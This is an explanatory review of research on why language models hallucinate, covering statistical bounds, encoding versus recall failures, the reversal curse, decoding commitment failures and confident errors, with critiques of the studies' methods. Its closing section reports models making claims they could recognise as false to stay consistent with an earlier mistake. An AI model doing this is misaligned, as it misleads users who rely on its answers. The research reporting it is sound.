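In the proof, 2 · err_iiv equals the share of valid text that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts, because the test is half valid statements and half errors. The model gives each accepted error a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted can't exceed the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of valid text rejected is the probability that the source generates a below-threshold statement, and the model's probability of generating one is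 within δ of that. Valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's below-threshold probability, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors make up the rest. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

If a person never appears in the training text, the classifier can't tell their true birthday from the other dates, so it gets about half the test wrong and 2 · err_iiv is close to 1. There are two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. A calibrated model will therefore almost always give a wrong date.

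For arbitrary facts in general, the bound again depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With s for this rate and N for the number of training examples, Kalai and colleagues showed that with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the birthday example, s is 0.20, |E| is 364 and N is 10 million, so the error rate is at least 0.153 − δ. With only 100,000 training examples and the same singleton rate, the third term would be about 0.33, which would make the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative. The result also assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Users who mostly ask about obscure people will probably see more errors.

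### What the argument doesn't cover

The results apply to base models because pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model generated above-threshold statements too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training should remove most of the mismatch. Further training can increase it again. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that errors persist through this later training because most tests reward guessing.

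Kalai and colleagues dispute the conclusion of some writers that hallucinations are inevitable. They say it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. The bound doesn't apply to such a system because it isn't calibrated. For the same reason, the bound wouldn't apply to a model that declines whenever it lacks a fact.

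Giving up calibration doesn't by itself prevent falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same assumptions about facts, they proved that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also produce falsehoods, calibrated or not. More training text can't eliminate these falsehoods as long as the model keeps innovating. The question-and-answer database avoids them because it never makes up a new arbitrary fact.

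Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that produced its whole answer at once would face the same statistical problem, because any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions. Their argument counters another common explanation, which is that models answer wrongly because they write one word at a time, so a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with some date.

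Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts appear only once in training text, because developers remove duplicate documents and because sources such as the minutes of public meetings contain plenty of facts that nobody repeats. This is plausible, but it means the singleton rate varies a lot between kinds of fact, so the rate should be measured separately for each kind.

The weakest assumption is probably that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It fits birthdays well but not nationalities, which a model can often guess from names, as in PopQA. For guessable facts, the real error rate could be well below the singleton rate.

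The argument also doesn't explain errors on facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala note that most books and articles are mentioned repeatedly in training text, yet models were notorious for inventing references. They suggest that the models may not have had enough capacity to store them all. BLOOM also got up to 45% of questions wrong even when around 10,000 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. Some of those documents won't have stated the fact, and strict matching against the answer key must have rejected some correct replies, but these problems probably don't explain all the errors.

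So the singleton rate helps explain errors where a fact was missing from the model's training data and the model generates a plausible one instead. It can't explain why a model gets a question wrong when the answer is in its weights. Such errors affect rare facts as well as well-known ones. Calderon and colleagues found that models have often encoded rare facts that they fail to recall.

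## Telling a missing fact from a failure to recall it

WikiProfile tests for the two failures separately. If a model can fill in the right fact in a passage it was likely trained on, the fact is probably in its weights. If it then wrongly answers a plain question about the same fact, the problem is recall. Calderon and colleagues built a procedure on this idea that needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

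### Building the questions

Calderon and colleagues used the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, because most developers probably train their models on Wikipedia. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out names, dates and other items that could serve as answers. It kept an item only if the text before it allowed just one answer without giving it away. For example, a sentence placing the airline Airlink in Johannesburg, South Africa, was unsuitable because anyone can guess the country from the city. Facts that might change over time were also excluded.

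Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the source text. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. Reverse questions often need an extra detail. For example, the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but other films may have premiered there too, so the reverse question also names the director.

Calderon and colleagues used Gemini with Google Search to check the questions, and dropped a fact if any of its questions had more than one answer. They then read the 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 as faulty. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

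Two of the ten tasks test whether a model has encoded the fact. In the completion task, the model continues the source text, typically about 100 words, which is cut off just before the object. Instruction-tuned models sometimes continue a text in an unexpected direction, so the second task, the contextual question, replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question. Four more tasks test recall without any context, using two direct and two reverse questions. In each pair, one question is close to the source's wording and the other is in everyday language. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

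### From grades to profiles

The model answers every question eight times at a temperature of 1, with an instruction to give only the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partially correct or "other", which covers refusals and irrelevant replies. The grade for a question q is:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two tasks with context. It knows the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions.

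Calderon and colleagues tested every model with and without thinking, which means generating intermediate text before the final answer. The Gemini and GPT-5 models have special training for this, so they switched it on and off. They told GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 to think step by step. Only replies without thinking count towards encoding, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. Each fact then gets one of five profiles:

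| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Models occasionally recalled a fact without thinking first, even though they didn't seem to have encoded it. This happened for at most 0.5% of facts, and Calderon and colleagues excluded those as probable noise.

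Take the invented lighthouse from earlier, and suppose its page says that it "is the work of the architect Marta Lind". A model might get these grades:

| Task | End of the prompt | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | "is the work of the architect" | 3 right, 1 wrong, 4 other: 0.75 | Not used |
| Contextual question | "The Kelmar lighthouse is the work of which architect?" | 7 right, 1 wrong: 0.88 | Not used |
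| Direct, source wording | The same question, without context | 3 right, 5 wrong: 0.38 | 7 right, 1 wrong: 0.88 |
| Direct, everyday wording | "Who designed the Kelmar lighthouse?" | 6 right, 2 wrong: 0.75 | 8 right: 1.00 |
| Reverse, source wording | "Which lighthouse is the work of the architect Marta Lind?" | 2 right, 6 wrong: 0.25 | 6 right, 2 wrong: 0.75 |
| Reverse, everyday wording | "What lighthouse did Marta Lind design?" | 1 right, 7 wrong: 0.13 | 5 right, 3 wrong: 0.63 |

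The model has encoded the fact. It passes only one of the four questions without thinking but all four with thinking, so the fact's profile is recall with thinking. If one more reply to the last question had been wrong, that question's grade would have been exactly 0.5, and the fact would have counted as a recall failure.

If a model gives no gradable reply to either question in a pair, the fact is left out of its results. This excluded 1–4% of facts for most models. A full run on a leading model costs roughly $500, and leaving out the multiple-choice questions makes it cheaper.

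### Results for 13 models

The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 | 11.4 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 18.1 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 26.9 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 0.5 |
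| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.9 | 28.1 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

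GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. Even with thinking, they failed on 11–12%. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5, had encoded fewer facts and had more recall failures.

In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. A model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the smallest model had encoded very few. Of the facts each model had encoded, the smallest recalled about 6% without thinking and the largest about 47%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more facts but can't necessarily access more of what it stores. The second claim is doubtful, since recall also improved a lot with size.

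Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was also larger than the encoding gap in nine other models, but not in the three smallest Gemma models.

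Models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without thinking. They recovered less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded, which suggests that thinking mostly helps them recall stored facts. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Prompting the Gemma models to think step by step worked less well. It made them more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight tries, but less likely to give it consistently.

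### The reversal curse

Many of the recall failures occur on reverse questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%.

This weakness is called the reversal curse, after a paper by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 further on statements about invented people that put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then named the right person from a description 96.7% of the time, but gave the right description from a name only 0.1% of the time. When the statements put the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained order and zero in reverse, where the right name was no more probable than a random one. Using a larger model, paraphrasing each statement 30 times, or adding other facts stated in both orders didn't help. However,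 models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the problem isn't a failure of logic.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, they then asked it to name the parent's famous child, and it did so at least once in ten tries for only 33%. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know what was in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. But Llama 1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

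This probably happens because models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. A sentence that mentions Tom Cruise and then his mother trains a model to produce her name after his, but not his name after hers. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation. In its controlled experiment, training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency of a few words to be very common and most to be rare. Many rare facts presumably appear in only one order.

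Calderon and colleagues argue that the curse is a failure of recall. If a model had no link from Marta Lind back to the lighthouse, a reverse question should be hard in any format. But when choosing from four options, none of the 13 models did notably worse on reverse questions, and nine did better.

But a model can also answer a reverse multiple-choice question without a reverse link. If the Kelmar lighthouse is one of the options, the model can start from it and recall Marta Lind in the usual direction. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found evidence for something like this in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, where they trained six chat models on the invented people from Berglund and colleagues' experiment. The table shows how often the models gave the right name when given a description.

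| Order in the training statements | Producing the name | Choosing it from four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

After description-first training, the models could produce names but did little better than chance at picking the same names from a list. Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, and the models started from a name at least 70% of the time. Starting from a name helps only if the model has learned to get from the name to the description. So a model may answer a multiple-choice question wrongly even when it has stored the fact, and a right answer shows only that the fact is stored in some form.

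That form may be one-directional. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse, and their evidence suggests that the models store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries. If ordinary models do the same, some failures on reverse questions come from missing entries rather than failed recall. Changing the architecture alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, since *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which models that read text in both directions still had reversal failures. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing the training data.

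### How much the method affects the results

The gap between encoding and recall comes partly from the definitions, because a model has encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but knows it only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose all six tests were equally hard and their results independent, and a model had a 90% chance of passing each one for popular facts and an 80% chance for rare facts. It would have encoded 99% of the popular facts and 96% of the rare ones, but would know only 66% and 41%. The gap between popular and rare facts would be 3 points in encoding and 25 in recall, which is close to Gemini 3 Pro's 5 and 21, even though context makes no difference in this example. The real effect is smaller, because a model that passes one test on a fact is more likely to pass the others. But the comparison by popularity is still only weak evidence that rare facts are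 mainly a recall problem.

Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with pass marks as high as 0.99. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures still made up a large share of errors. The results therefore depend little on the choice of 0.5 as the pass mark. But the researchers didn't vary the one-of-two and all-of-four rules, so the effect of those rules is untested.

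The separate scores for direct questions are more informative. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled about 65% of its encoded facts when it had to pass all four questions, and 82.9% when only the direct questions counted. So ignoring the reverse questions removes about half of these recall failures. The rest amount to about 16% of all facts, four times as many as it failed to encode. Anyone repeating the procedure could also compare the contextual question with the same direct question alone, since the two differ in little except the context.

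Another worry is that a model might infer the answer from the long context rather than remember it. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by turning thinking off and removing questions with guessable answers. For example, they removed a question about the Strait of Hormuz because its text included the strait's Persian name, which gave away the answer, Iran. The smallest Gemma model's low encoding score suggests that the contexts don't simply give the answers away, but a stronger model could be better at using subtle clues. Researchers could measure this by running the completion task on pages about events after a model's training ended, since the model would have to infer any answers it got right.

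Multiple choice is easier than producing an answer, but random guessing can't explain the results. Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options so that the correct answer appeared in each position exactly twice in eight tries, and a random guesser would pass a given question only about 3% of the time. A model could still do well by ruling out implausible options. This matters less when comparing direct with reverse questions, since both are multiple choice, but the wrong options may be easier to rule out in one direction than the other.

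Selecting encoded facts could also make reverse questions look unfairly hard, because the encoding tasks have the same answers as the direct questions. But reverse questions were still harder when Calderon and colleagues repeated the comparison on all facts, and separately for each type of answer.

The choice of grader seems to matter little, since a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with Gemini on 98.2% of 4,160 replies. Eight replies per question are enough to estimate overall percentages, which varied by about half a point when Calderon and colleagues resampled the replies. Eight are less reliable for diagnosing a single fact. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will pass it only about 59% of the time with eight gradable replies, so borderline facts need more replies.

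The existing data can't show whether the results hold outside Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, and even the rare ones have a Wikipedia page. The 95–98% figure is therefore weak evidence about facts from company records, local news or specialist papers. Even the best models got most of the hardest questions in Li's test wrong, and many of those facts may be missing from the models.

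### When a model gets a fact wrong that it normally gets right

Rewording the questions made no significant difference to overall scores on WikiProfile, but the text around a question can cause errors. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) studied such errors with a method called WACK ("Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge").

WACK first tests what a model knows by asking each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The prompt includes three example questions with correct answers. If all six replies contain the reference answer, the model counts as knowing the answer. If none do, Simhi and colleagues attribute the error to ignorance. They exclude questions for which only some of the replies contain the reference answer.

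They then ask the known questions again with one of four changes to the prompt:

- **Truthful:** an instruction to give factual and precise answers.
- **Persona:** a request for help with very hard questions, written in the style of a particular character.
- **Alice and Bob:** a story, with typing errors, about a weaker student who needs only half marks to pass a test.
- **Snowballing:** three example questions with false answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

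Any wrong answer now counts as an error despite knowledge. The table shows how often three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters made such errors. The two sets of questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both common tests.

| Change to the prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| Persona | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| Alice and Bob | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Snowballing | 11–18% | 16–24% |

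Even an instruction to be accurate led to some errors. Mistral 7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific after this instruction. The instruction may not be the only cause, because the prompts that included it also had one example instead of three. Among questions that two models both knew, the overlap between their errors was only 10–36%, so one model's errors are a poor guide to another's.

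Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected 9–51% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt, but only about 1–3% of the errors from ignorance. Some of this difference was expected, because a model that has answered a question correctly six times out of six is likely to answer it correctly again after almost any change to the prompt, while a model that has failed it six times is not.

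The two methods can classify the same error differently. Suppose a model never names Marta Lind when asked who designed the lighthouse, but names her when given the Wikipedia passage. WACK would count this as ignorance, because it never tests the model with the passage, while WikiProfile would count it as a failure of recall. WACK is therefore better for checking whether a particular prompt causes errors on questions that a model normally gets right. If a model gets a question wrong however it is asked, the completion task is the better test of whether the fact is missing.

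## How decoding picks a wrong answer when the right one is available

Some wrong answers arise at the last step, when decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than any wrong answer and still output a wrong one, because decoding compares tokens rather than whole answers.

### Several wordings of one answer

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem in multiple-choice tests. In one question, the model has to choose what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". "Bathtub" would also be a good answer, but it isn't one of the options. Any probability the model gives to "Bathtub" is taken from "Whirlpool bath", so the model may rank "Puddle" higher even if it puts most of its probability on baths of some kind. This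 surface-form competition also affects factual questions. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but it ranks "Canada" above the rarer "U.S. of A."

A researcher who checks for a stored fact by comparing the probabilities of candidate answers may therefore be measuring how common each wording is. Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the probability the answer has without the question:

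score(a) = P(a | question) / P(a | a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:")

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral prompt, while "Puddle" has 0.01 and 0.001. After the question, "Puddle" is ten times as probable as "Whirlpool bath". But "Whirlpool bath" is 100 times as probable after the question as after the neutral prompt, and "Puddle" only ten times, so "Whirlpool bath" gets the higher score. On OpenBookQA, a science test, this correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%.

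Higher accuracy after correcting for competing wordings doesn't prove that they caused the original errors. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows when competing wordings can't have changed the model's choice. If the top option has a probability of 0.55 and the second has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if all of that went to synonyms of the second option, its total would be only 0.45. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the choices made by instruction-tuned models. For models that did better with the options listed, the correction generally lowered accuracy. Surface-form competition is therefore a minor problem for a modern assistant choosing from options listed in its prompt.

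A closed-book question usually comes without a list of answers to choose from. Holtzman and colleagues expected less trouble in this case, because if most of the probability lies on valid strings, the generated answer is likely to be valid. That is true of sampling, but greedy decoding takes the single most probable token at each step, so it can choose a wrong answer when the right answer's probability is split among several tokens.

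### Saint Basil's Cathedral

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" (presumably the start of "Cathedral") 0.131, for a total of 0.490. The wrong token "Mos" (presumably the start of "Moscow") has 0.312, which is less than that total but more than any one of the three. Greedy decoding therefore picks "Mos", and the answer continues from there.

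Sampling would do better in this case, and how much better depends on the temperature. Dividing every logit by a temperature t is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/t and rescaling, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. The squared probabilities of the three right tokens add up to 0.090, and the wrong token's probability of 0.312 squares to 0.097. The table shows how the probability on these four tokens is split between the right tokens and the wrong one.

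| Temperature | Right answer's three tokens | "Mos" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 32% |
| 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 92% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

Decoding picks the right answer most of the time at temperature 1, about half the time at 0.5 and never when it is greedy. The real shares are lower because these figures leave out the other tokens, which have the remaining 0.198 of the probability and gain more as the temperature rises. A right first token can also lead to a wrong answer, such as "Saint Petersburg".

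Greedy decoding can also fail when several wrong answers start with the same token. Suppose a model answering the question about the Kelmar lighthouse gives the correct answer, "Marta Lind", a probability of 0.40, "Erik Dahl" 0.25 and "Erik Holm" 0.20. Marta Lind is the most probable answer, but "Erik" is the most probable first token, at 0.45, so greedy decoding writes "Erik" and then "Dahl". A search that compared complete answers would find Marta Lind.

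### How often the right answer was available

Yeom and colleagues measured how much first-token probability the right answer had when a model answered wrongly. They took the accepted answers to each question from TriviaQA or Natural Questions, wrote each one with different capitalisation and with and without a leading space, and collected the first token of every version. They then added up the probabilities of these tokens, of which there were usually 12 to 20. If the total was at least 0.2 and the greedy answer was wrong, they called the error a commitment failure. The table shows the results for nine instruction-tuned models, each tested on 3,000 questions. The last column counts only the commitment failures in which the first token was already wrong.

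| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures (share of wrong answers) | First token wrong (share of wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2,671 | 466 (17%) | 97 (3.6%) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2,262 | 589 (26%) | 128 (5.7%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 (6.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
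| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,054 | 577 (28%) | 157 (7.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (8.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

Commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest models and 47% in the largest Llama model. The share also rose with a cut-off of 0.4 instead of 0.2, from about 7% in the smallest models to 37% in Llama 70B. The number of commitment failures in the Llama models nearly doubled, from 401 to 780, so the share didn't rise only because larger models made fewer errors of other kinds.

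Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often go wrong on things they know. The table supports this much less than the 47% suggests. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token matched the right answer and the error came later. In one of their examples, the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". The measure credits all the probability on "Adam" to Smith, although much of it may belong to Levine. In the lighthouse example, if the right answer were Erik Holm, the measure would give it 0.45, but the model's probability for that answer is only 0.20. Similarly, "The" counts towards the right answer whenever an accepted name starts with it.

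The stricter cases, in which the first token was wrong, made up 3–10% of errors. Their number changed little as models grew. Llama had 157 at 3 billion parameters and 170 at 70 billion, and Qwen had 128 at 4 billion and 114 at 72 billion. These cases still became a larger share of Llama's errors, mainly because its total number of errors fell.

Grading may explain some of the other 80%. An answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer word for word. Yeom and colleagues use "George Washington Carver" as an example of a wrong answer that starts like the right one, "George Washington", but it would count as correct under their own rule because it contains the full name. The actual errors that began with two matching tokens must have been of a different kind, and some may have been right answers in a form that the answer key didn't list. In the two largest tuned models, errors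 with two matching tokens made up about 80% of those with a matching first token, and the models gave the second token a probability close to 1, as one would expect if many of these answers were right.

Checks of similar graders are more reassuring. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) read 40 answers that an exact-match rule had marked wrong and found only one that was essentially right. But they drew the 40 from errors in general, and the share could be quite different among answers that start like the right one. They also found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 66% of TriviaQA questions and 31% of Natural Questions correctly on all six tries, while Yeom and colleagues measured 32% for the same model on questions from both sets. Much of the difference may arise because Simhi and colleagues showed the model three example questions and left out questions with long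 answers. It would still be worth reading a sample of commitment failures before relying on the 47%.

The evidence for longer answers is less clear. Yeom and colleagues also asked Qwen3.5 9B to answer in complete sentences and looked at the point where the answer appeared. When the model was wrong, the average probability of the right answer was 0.77 according to their main text, but near zero at every step according to their appendix. These can't both be true of the same replies, so the findings are most reliable for answers of one to three tokens.

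### Split probability or a stronger rival

Grouping the tokens that begin the same answer, and choosing the group with the highest total probability, would correct at most about half of the strict cases, even if the grouping were perfect. It would work in the Saint Basil's example, where the total is 0.490 for the right answer and 0.312 for the wrong one. But in all nine tuned models, the wrong token in the median strict case was more probable than all of the right answer's tokens combined. The ratio was 1.13 in the smallest models, and 1.45 and 1.65 in the largest Llama and Qwen models.

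Yeom and colleagues tried a version of this remedy on the 50 most probable first tokens they had saved for each question. The table shows how many strict cases it recovered in the largest models. The counts are calculated from their percentages and rounded.

| Model | Strict cases | Recovered by grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 170 | 2.4% (about 4) |
| Qwen2.5 72B, tuned | 114 | 1.8% (about 2) |
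| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 210 | 5.7% (about 12) |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 119 | 6.7% (about 8) |

The paper describes its method for merging alternative wordings only briefly. If the method merged "Paris" with "paris" but not "Saint" with "St", a better one might recover more right answers. However, large tuned models leave little to merge. In the median strict case, the most probable right token in the tuned Llama 70B held 99% of the right answer's first-token probability, compared with 81% in the base version. The right answer usually lost because a wrong answer was more probable, not because its own probability was split among different wordings.

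This also affects how to read one of the study's main comparisons. In Qwen3.5 9B, the most probable token of the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in the strict cases and 0.78 in correct answers. The difference is mostly because the right answer had less total probability in the strict cases, where the appendix gives an average of about 0.26, compared with 0.79 in correct answers. Yeom and colleagues present it as a difference in how the model spread the same amount of probability, but by "the same amount" they meant only that both groups were above 0.2.

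### What instruction tuning changes

Larger tuned models assign higher probability to their wrong answers. In the strict cases, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 to 0.57 across the tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 across the tuned Llama models. In base models, it mostly stayed near 0.30. Yeom and colleagues call this increase sharpening and attribute it to instruction tuning combined with size. The Llama results are the better evidence, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the smaller ones, and three of the four small Qwen base models had fewer than 40 strict cases each.

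Sharpening explains a wrong answer's confidence better than it explains the error itself. If tuning sharpened every distribution evenly, as a lower temperature does, the most probable token would stay the same, and so would every greedy answer. Commitment failures were also common before tuning, rising from 18% to 40% of errors across the Llama base models. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, they made up 42% of errors before tuning and 41% after. Both of the largest models also answered slightly more questions correctly after tuning. Tuning most likely makes both right and wrong answers more decisive without creating most of the errors.

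One plausible source of the stronger rival answer is a more frequent association in the training text, as when GPT-4 named the author of the better-known *Choke*. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this idea by writing descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and adding one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity fits Enrico Fermi and excludes Albert Einstein, but special relativity is so strongly associated with Einstein that a model may choose him anyway. Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% when the prompt identified the candidates only by name. The models made many errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

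Hu and colleagues also give a mathematical account, in which the model picks the more frequent association if the rest of the prompt doesn't favour either candidate. This assumption is strong, because the added fact is supposed to favour one of them. Their questions also require the model to compare two people and sometimes to handle a negation, so some errors may be failures of reasoning. The results are good evidence that a familiar association can override a fact the model has stored, but weaker evidence of how often this happens with plain questions.

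### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A high probability on a wrong answer might mean that the model has learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) ruled this out as far as possible with the WACK method, which counts a wrong answer only if the model has already answered the same question correctly six times out of six. This time the added text was either the story about Alice and Bob or a child's request for help with a school project.

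The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the confident side of the cut-off. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

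For the base Mistral model, an error counted as "confident" if its first-token probability exceeded 0.5, a fairly modest standard that about 20% of the errors met. After instruction tuning, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more. These results fit the sharpening that Yeom and colleagues measured in different models with a different method.

Confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared the child's request with the Alice and Bob story, measuring confidence by first-token probability. Of the questions that produced a confident error under either prompt, 18–36% did so under both, compared with 3–13% for randomly chosen errors. They also removed apparent errors that were close to the reference answer, such as synonyms and near-identical spellings. This excluded 10–45% of the errors, so strict matching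 probably explains few of those that remained.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with more natural prompts, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. With these prompts, three base models gave wrong answers to 4–11% of the questions they knew. Across base and tuned models, 9–43% of such errors were confident. Multiplying the upper figures gives just under 5%, so confident errors probably affected fewer than one in 20 of the questions a model could answer. A user who relies on the model's confidence won't catch these errors.

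Changing the temperature would rarely fix these errors. If a wrong first token has a probability of 0.9 and a single right token has the remaining 0.1, nine in ten samples will be wrong at temperature 1, and about 99 in 100 at temperature 0.5. The model answered the same questions correctly with a plainer prompt, so it is better to try removing unnecessary text or adding a few worked examples first.

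### How an early error affects the rest of a reply

A language model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output, so an early mistake can cause later ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models were making false claims to stay consistent with an earlier error, even though they could recognise those claims as false, and called this snowballing.

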